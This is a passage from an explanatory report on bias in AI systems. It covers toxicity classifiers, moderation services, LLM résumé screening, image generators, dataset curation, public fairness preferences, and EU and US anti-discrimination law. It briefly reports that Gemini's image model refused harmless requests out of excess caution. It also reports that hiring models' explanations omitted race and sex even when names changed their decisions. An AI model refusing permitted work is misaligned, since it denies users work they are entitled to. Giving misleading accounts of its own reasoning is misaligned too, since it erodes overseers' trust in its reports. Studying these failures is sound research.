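*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several corrections on 86,000 tweets from the second collection. One method trains a simple model on only the swear words in each tweet, and encourages the main model to learn whatever the simple one can't capture. Others keep only the third of the tweets that are easiest or hardest for a model to classify. The first three columns of figures show how often the resulting classifiers flagged harmless tweets. The last shows, in percentage points, how much more often they flagged tweets by Black authors than tweets by white authors.

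| Correction | Mentions of minority identities | Swear words | African American English | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Swear words only | 14.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Swear words and identity terms | 11.2% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Hardest third of tweets | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Easiest third of tweets | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| Some tweets relabelled | – | – | 12.7% | 3.7 |

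Correcting for swear words made the classifier flag more harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The model may have replaced one shortcut with another, as the image classifiers did with cars and backgrounds. But its accuracy also fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, so it may simply have become worse. Correcting for both kinds of word together improved results on swearing nearly as much and changed results on identity mentions little.

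The conflict also appeared when only the training tweets changed. Training on the easiest tweets reduced false alarms about identity mentions the most, but it increased false alarms for African American English and widened the gap between Black and white authors. A curator who checked only identity terms would have chosen the worst dataset for dialect. These results are averages of three runs, and the dialect result for the easiest tweets varied considerably between runs.

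Relabelling was the most effective method for reducing dialect bias. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white users. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. They warn against using this method in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and they recommend employing people who speak the dialect. They report relabelling results only for dialect and race, not for the other biases.

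Biased labels can also damage models that write text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make the output of GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. One was to finetune it on comments that annotators had labelled harmless. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the models worse at continuing text, especially text in African American English. For example, the models were more likely to change the subject.

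The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method roughly doubled it for harmless tweets in the English more typical of white users, but multiplied it by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger correction widened the disparity. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high for African American English as for the other dialect, and another method at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the toxicity labels, from which a model learns to avoid the dialect along with the abuse.

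### Moderation by newer systems

These experiments used models that are now out of date, but later audits have found similar problems. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All five missed too much hate speech that relied on hints instead of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. But they also flagged too many harmless posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and too many replies that argued against hate speech.

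Lowering how sure the system must be before it flags a post would catch more veiled abuse but also flag more harmless posts about the same groups, so a company can't fix both errors by changing this threshold. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", so they need to get better at telling abuse from ordinary mentions.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are particularly hard to moderate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a widely used service rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

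In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) found that none of eight language models reliably agreed with community members' labels for 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labeled each post. Four of the models were built for moderation and four were general-purpose, and both kinds did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

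The test may exaggerate some failures. Three of the moderation systems could only flag or score a post. The researchers counted a flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although a post can break the rules for other reasons. The community annotators also assumed the author belonged to the group, but moderation systems usually lack that information. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o and three small ones, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

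### Audits of résumé screening

Auditors usually test hiring models on otherwise comparable résumés with names that suggest different sexes and races. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, women scored 0.45 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than white applicants.

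The small racial average hid two larger differences in opposite directions. Black men scored 0.30 points less than white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points more than white women. A developer who corrected the two averages separately would deduct 0.45 points from every woman and add 0.07 to every Black applicant. The last column shows what would happen:

| Group | Original score, compared with white men | After both corrections |
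|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| White women | +0.22 | −0.23 |
| Black women | +0.38 | 0 |

Women and men would now have equal average scores, and so would Black and white applicants. But white women would have gone from an advantage to a disadvantage, and Black men would have gained little. Kearns and colleagues called this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

The differences are small but can matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an extended version of the study with five models. All five favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores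 than white men.

Other audits have found bias in different directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval (2024)* tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to the American research organisation Brookings, résumés with white-associated names were favoured in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black-associated names in 8.6%. Résumés with names associated with Black men did especially badly.

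In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. An and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, so the direction of its gender bias apparently depended on how researchers tested it. An and colleagues asked for a score rather than a yes or no, but the résumés and job details also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

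None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and ten of the 12 tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The model that favoured women most had no significant racial bias. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models reversed the earlier bias. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and no access to the training data. They also report race and sex separately, so their averages could hide a penalty for Black men.

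A single model can both favour and disadvantage the same group within one task. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An audit that looked only at hiring decisions would miss the lower pay recommendations.

### How context changes the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, one model's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The largest differences were about 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the instruction, but up to 15 for some single wordings. The bias consistently favoured Black applicants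 and women.

Small changes to the task had hard-to-predict effects. Three leading models of the time favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no. The bias disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations never mentioned race or sex, even when changing the name had changed the decision.

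Karvonen and Marks then altered the models' internal representations. They found the directions that distinguish Black from white applicants and men from women, and moved every applicant's representation to the midpoint of both. This reduced the bias to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. Performance fell little in two models but more in a third, whose score on a test of general knowledge dropped from 73.2% to 69.5%. The correction dealt with race and sex together, but the researchers did not test combinations of the two.

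These audits show that biases can differ by attribute, by combination of attributes and by context, but they don't identify the training examples that caused them. An employer that finetunes one of these models on its past decisions may find that the model and the decisions have opposite biases. If the decisions favour men and the model favours women, giving women's résumés extra weight could overcorrect. The employer should therefore test the model before and after finetuning, with the prompt it will use in practice. None of these audits compared older with younger applicants, so the employer can't use them to predict how a model will treat older women.

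### Gemini's historical images

Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* found that a component of the image generator Stable Diffusion associated men with science and careers, and women with the arts and family. Developers can counteract this by making a generator show more varied people, but its images may then be inaccurate when a prompt describes a particular group.

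In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini app's ability to create images of people, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as "football players", because its users come from all over the world. But the tuning did not account for requests where the images clearly should not show a range, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

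The statement doesn't describe the tuning in detail, so it is unclear whether training examples, hidden instructions or something else caused the problems. It also gives no figures for how often either problem occurred.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured a similar conflict in two other generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They compiled 756 descriptions of participants in historical events and recorded the participants' races or sexes. They then requested images with and without an instruction to show diverse people, and used software to classify the faces.

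The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race, averaged over two wordings of the instruction. Accuracy is the share of seven racial categories that an image correctly included or left out. The last column is the average number of racial groups shown beyond those actually involved.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Extra racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Show diverse people | 56.5% | 2.1 |
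| Show diverse people, after step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Show diverse people, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction reduced accuracy, but supplying the relevant facts raised it above its level without the instruction. The images were not very accurate even without the instruction, so the instruction caused only part of the inaccuracy. Stable Diffusion's accuracy also fell, but by less.

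The paper's headline figure, a 182% increase in departures from the real level of diversity, is less informative because it averages a 57% increase for race with a 307% increase for sex, where the starting figure was very small. One of the two DALL-E 3 results for sex also matches a Stable Diffusion result on all four measures, which suggests a copying mistake.

The experiment has other limits. A language model wrote the historical labels, and human checkers found about 93% of a sample correct. The software also judged race and sex from appearance, which can be wrong. More importantly, every prompt had a historical answer, so the results don't show whether adding facts would preserve diversity in ordinary requests, such as a picture of a doctor. Both models are several generations old, so the figures show the risk of a blanket instruction but don't measure how often image generators make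 this mistake in late 2026.

### Where better data would help and where someone must choose

Some of these conflicts come from missing information. A moderator who understands African American English can recognise a harmless greeting without overlooking abuse, so better labels could make a filter fairer and more accurate. An image generator can learn to vary the people in an ordinary street scene while keeping a historical scene accurate. A curator could teach this by including both kinds of request in the training data, although Wan and colleagues changed the prompts instead.

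Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate because the text of a post may not show whether the slur is meant as an insult. Suppose 100 posts use a slur in the same words, 80 of them by members of the group as a friendly greeting and 20 by outsiders as an insult. A filter that uses only the text must treat all 100 alike. It can either remove the 80 greetings along with the insults or leave all 100 posts online, and training it on more labelled posts would not help. Information about who wrote each post might help, but collecting it would threaten users' privacy. The platform therefore has to decide which mistake is worse, or how much it should know about its users.

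The hiring audits compare equally qualified applicants, so a model that ignored names would treat all four race and sex groups equally. A curator could add copies of each résumé with names from every group and the same label. This might not be enough, because other details can also suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants connected with historically Black colleges, such as Howard University, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. They treated this as racial bias, but an employer might consider some information about colleges relevant to the job. More data can show how well a college predicts performance, but not whether using that prediction is fair when it also separates applicants by race.

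Image generators also need a standard for how to represent people in ordinary requests. Suppose 20% of a country's surgeons are women, and a user asks for ten pictures of a surgeon there. Matching the real proportion would mean showing two women, while equal representation would mean showing five. Showing two is more accurate but repeats an existing imbalance. Showing five may challenge a stereotype but gives a false impression of the profession. A curator can build a dataset for either standard but cannot use the data to decide between them.

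## What curators, the public and the law say about priorities

If the data can't settle whether two or five of ten pictured surgeons should be women, people have to decide. Often the curator does, within the limits of a budget and the law. Researchers have interviewed curators about such choices and asked members of the public which kind of fairness they prefer. The law rules out some options but seldom ranks the rest.

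### Interviews with 30 curators

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair. The researchers let them define fairness for themselves, and found three dimensions in their answers:

- Composition: the dataset represents a diverse range of people or things.
- Process: the people who supply and label the data get fair pay, and curators get credit for their work.
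- Release: the data are transparent and open to others.

The methods described so far deal only with the dataset's composition, and improving it can make the collection process less fair. One curator said that scraping the web may be the most efficient way to build a fair dataset, because collecting diverse data ethically is so hard and expensive. Another pointed out that collecting photographs in remote regions might mean supplying smartphones and hiring people there. If a curator with $10,000 raises the payment per photograph from $5 to $10 to pay people fairly, the budget buys 1,000 photographs instead of 2,000. If the model's loss for a group is proportional to 1/n, as in the earlier example, that loss doubles, so the model becomes less accurate for the group being paid more unless the budget grows.

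Privacy and copyright create similar conflicts. One curator worked on a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law did not allow its release. Others stored only the web addresses of images to avoid violating copyright. But links break, so a balanced dataset can become unbalanced as its images disappear.

Curators also described conflicts between goals for a dataset's composition. One said that a dataset can't be fully diverse in race, geography and time of day at once: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." That is too pessimistic if the aim is to balance each attribute separately, since raking can often balance the totals for several attributes at once. The claim is more accurate when every combination of attributes has to be well represented. Five racial groups, ten regions and four times of day make 200 combinations, so 1,000 photographs would provide only five of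 each.

Zhao and colleagues sort the wider obstacles into five levels:

| Level | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Individual | Curators' own backgrounds influence their choices in ways they may not notice |
| Discipline | Researchers get more recognition for models than for datasets |
| Organisation | Money is short, especially for expert annotators and long-term maintenance |
| Regulation | Laws differ between countries, and many curators don't know them well |
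| Society and politics | People disagree about what fairness means, and its meaning changes |

Some of these obstacles set priorities that no one has discussed. One curator described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the model worked for the other 99%. These clients are weighting each group by its size, the rule that protects small groups least.

Interviews are good at uncovering considerations that published papers leave out. They can't show how common each problem is, especially because Zhao and colleagues first approached creators of public datasets, then found others through social media and referrals. Most of the 30 interviewees were from North America and Europe. The researchers didn't test any models, so it is unclear whether the compromises made a model less fair. Curators may also remember their decisions as more principled than they were.

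### Which criterion the public prefers

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries. The researchers explained four fairness criteria: equal numbers selected from each group, equal selection rates, equal true positive rates, and error-rate parity. Participants then chose the most appropriate criterion for hiring salespeople, for giving art awards to students and for giving awards to employees. The analysis covers only the 1,533 people who correctly answered at least four of eight comprehension questions.

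| Country | People who passed | Most popular criterion | Chose the same criterion all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Error-rate parity | 37.2% |
| France | 241 | Equal numbers | 34.6% |
| Japan | 496 | Equal true positive rates | 40.1% |
| United States | 284 | Equal true positive rates | 30.3% |

Country made more difference than sex or religion. Sasaki and colleagues suggest French participants favoured equal numbers because of their country's efforts to balance representation at work. But they also say these participants may have picked the criterion that was easiest to understand, or the first on the list. Either of these explanations is hard to dismiss, because fewer than a quarter of the French sample passed the comprehension test.

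If participants had chosen among the four criteria at random, only about 6% would have picked the same one in all three scenarios. Many therefore seem to have had a stable preference. Still, most changed their answer at least once, even though two of the scenarios were about men and women at work.

Other studies have found different preferences. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) concluded that equal selection rates best matched people's judgements about predictions of crime and skin cancer. Sasaki and colleagues cite a survey of 258 people about recruitment and interviews with 12 people about child protection, both of which found support for error-rate parity. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to prefer "calibrated fairness" for loans, which means dividing the money in proportion to how likely each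 applicant is to repay. This differs from calibration in the sense used here.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers asked about different decisions and offered different options. Sasaki and colleagues, for example, didn't include calibration as an option, so their survey can't show which side of the COMPAS dispute the public would take.

Preferences also depend on what is at stake. In the 2019 study, participants cared more about accuracy than equality when a prediction could change the course of a defendant's life. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study in which people leaned more towards equal true positive rates when the scenario was riskier. Both findings make sense if people pay more attention to mistakes that could do more harm.

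How an algorithm is described matters too. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments on hiring and criminal justice. People of all political views liked algorithms that equalised outcomes between groups and disliked those that favoured privileged groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated algorithms that explicitly favoured marginalised groups as highly as the equalising ones, while conservatives and white participants rated them as poorly as those that favoured privileged groups. An employer asking people about the same weights might therefore get different answers depending on whether it describes them as "correcting a shortage of older women" or "favouring older women".

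People may also want different criteria for different attributes. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI expertise chose fairness criteria for individual features of an algorithm, and at least 20 of them used more than one. The most popular was counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if only the attribute changes. One participant wanted this for age, but another comment was that applicants from abroad should succeed at the same rate as the native population. A curator who applied one criterion to every attribute would not fully satisfy both wishes.

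It would be better to ask an employer whether a particular trade-off is acceptable than which criterion is fairest. In the invented results compared earlier, moving from dataset B to dataset C cuts the age gap from 16 points to 6, but raises the sex gap from 3 points to 6 and overall error from 11% to 12%. People can judge that trade-off without learning any definitions, and their answers would give some indication of how much weight they put on each measure.

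### When annotators disagree

Curators also set priorities when they turn several people's opinions into one label. Suppose seven outsiders consider a post offensive and three members of the group it mentions consider it harmless. The curator has at least three options:

- Take a majority vote, which labels the post offensive.
- Keep every label, which records that 70% of annotators found it offensive.
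- Choose whose opinions count. A jury of eight group members and four outsiders would probably call it harmless.

Majority voting is simple and works well when disagreements are careless mistakes. But one curator told Zhao and colleagues that it can stifle diverse opinions on subjective questions. Curators who want to preserve disagreement also face paper reviewers who may treat low agreement as a sign of poor data.

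Keeping every annotator's label doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models to predict each annotator's judgement separately. On seven classification tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained on combined labels. But when a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, someone still has to turn the separate predictions into one decision.

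Gordon and colleagues (2022) make that choice explicit in *Jury Learning*. Their model predicts how individual annotators would respond to a comment, and the developer specifies the mix of people on a simulated jury. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed, so the outcome for those comments depended on whose views the system represented.

A simulated juror is only a prediction, and a few annotators can't speak for everyone who shares their race or religion. The method also requires information about annotators that curators often can't get. Some of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed said that data vendors kept annotators' identities secret, and one said that asking annotators about parts of their personal lives may be illegal in some countries.

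### Giving affected people a say

Participatory methods let the people affected by a system help set its priorities. Curators can hold workshops, ask participants to rank finished models, or calculate weights from their judgements. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) took the last approach. Members of the public judged the fairness of a prediction program for kidney transplants, and the researchers estimated how much each of six criteria had influenced their judgements.

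Equal accuracy had the most influence for all three sensitive attributes, and equal true positive rates had almost none. But the program looked unfair in its true positive rates, with gaps of up to about 0.5 by age and 0.46 by gender. A developer who adopted the public's weights would have had little reason to fix these gaps. The participants came from an online survey platform, so the weights may not reflect what transplant patients want.

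*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that takes donated food to charities and has to balance need against travelling distance. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each built a model of their own priorities, and these models voted on where a donation should go. The researchers reported that this made the distribution fairer and that participants saw the process as fairer. The process also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. The case is encouraging, but it involved a single service whose participants already shared a purpose.

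Involving people in the decision doesn't avoid the problem of choosing weights, because somebody still chooses who takes part. Suppose ten people rank datasets A to D from the earlier example, giving three points to their first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Managers care about overall error and rank them A, B, C, D. Older applicants care about the age gap and rank them D, C, A, B. A wins with 22 points if the group has six managers and four applicants, but D wins with 21 if it has three managers and seven applicants.

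Critics also object that participation can be token, because a company might consult people after it has made the important decisions, then use their involvement to defend the result. Curators told Zhao and colleagues about a similar problem, "ethics washing", in which organisations promote fairness without changing their practices. One curator was troubled that a few companies are free to define what is fair.

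One argument for participation is that the curator otherwise decides alone, and one curator is even less representative than a small panel. Better design can also reduce the risk that the panel is unrepresentative or that the consultation is token, meaning that participants could not have changed anything. An organisation can announce beforehand which decisions participants can change, recruit enough people from the groups most at risk, and publish how the result differed from its original plan. These steps don't guarantee that the panel's decision is right, and a majority of participants may still neglect a small group.

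### European law on bias and sensitive data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take measures to prevent and reduce any they find. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications, so the duty will cover an employer that builds one for its own use. Article 10 doesn't specify which bias to correct first when two conflict.

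The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law dated July 8, amended the Act. According to an unofficial guide of the same name, the amendments took effect on July 27 and delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for uses such as hiring. The Article 10 duties will therefore apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

The amendments also moved the rules on using sensitive data to correct bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may process "special categories" of personal data for this purpose, but only if strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

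1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and strong privacy measures protect them.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

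Article 4a now also lets developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI systems, process such data under the same safeguards, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement reinstated the strict necessity test, so widening the permission did not weaken the standard.

The special categories come from European data protection law and include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The employer could therefore balance its résumés by sex and age under the ordinary rules on personal data, but would have to satisfy Article 4a to include ethnicity. If it corrects ethnic bias, deletes the labels under the deletion rule and then corrects for age, it can no longer check whether the second correction brought the ethnic bias back. It would be safer to correct both together and test for spillover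 before deleting the labels.

### American law on treatment and impact

American employment law has two concepts of discrimination that can conflict. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about an employer that required a school diploma or a test score that had little to do with the job. Congress added it in 1991 to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

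In a disparate-impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A better-balanced finetuning dataset might be such an alternative.

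Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the model had equal error rates for both groups but shortlisted 45% of the men and 31% of the women. The women's rate is only 69% of the men's, so a model that satisfies one fairness criterion exactly could still need a legal defence.

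Fixing the disparity can also be legally risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs based on race or sex. This would probably rule out many methods that correct a hiring model's scores separately for each group, which makes changing the training data more attractive.

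Since 2025 the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. In April that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to limit it. In December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated June 9, concluded that the hiring guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, which pressures them to make decisions based on race. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and any alternative a worker proposes must be just as effective. On that reading, a worker could hardly rely on dataset C from the earlier example, because it raises overall error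 from 10% to 12%.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and claims under state law remain possible. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said that courts continued to cite the 1978 guidelines. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has already withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, as Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports. The federal government is therefore discouraging employers from paying attention to disparities that private plaintiffs can still sue over.

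Whether reweighting training data counts as disparate treatment is unsettled. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and it cites a ruling that extends similar reasoning to sex. An employer that gives each man's résumé a weight of 0.83 because he is a man would be vulnerable to this argument. But reweighting, unlike New Haven's decision in *Ricci*, takes no result away from anyone who has already earned it. The Supreme Court also said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, and choosing a finetuning dataset is arguably part of that design.

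Age discrimination falls under a separate law, which protects workers aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court has held that this law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Office of Legal Counsel left disparate-impact claims about age out of its opinion. An American employer therefore takes less legal risk by giving extra weight to older applicants' résumés than by giving it to women's.

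### Balancing without group labels

This difference between the attributes could produce the kind of conflict the employer wants to avoid. If its lawyers allow it to use age but not sex, it could reweight its 60 younger and 40 older shortlisted candidates so that both age groups count equally. As shown earlier, this would lower women's share from 40% to 35%, because only four of the 40 women are older.

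The employer couldn't discover this without sex labels. If 36 of the 40 women had been older, the same weights would have raised women's share to 48%. The age totals are identical in both cases, so the employer couldn't tell from them whether the correction helps or harms women. Knowing that there are 40 women wouldn't be enough either, because the result depends on how many of them are older, so joint balancing needs both labels for the same people.

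Removing names and other clues from the résumés doesn't solve this problem, since a model can still learn from work history or career breaks. Methods that infer the groups, such as Auto-D3M, only partly replace labels, because the inferred groups may not match sex or age, and a developer with no labels can't check whether they do.

The United States is losing one official source of such information. For six decades, employers reported the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC, which used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end the collection. The vote doesn't forbid employers from keeping their own records, but it removes one reason to do so. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*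 (2026) reports that the June opinion had already made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

How a rule affects joint balancing depends on what it forbids. If it bars group labels only from hiring decisions, the curator can still use them to choose weights and to test the finished model, which does not take them as input. If the rule also bars them from training but allows testing, the employer can measure a conflict but cannot correct it by weighting groups. The employer could still collect work samples from every applicant or fix mislabeled training examples, then check whether the gaps had narrowed. If the employer may not collect group labels at all, it can make the same changes but will not know whether they helped older women.
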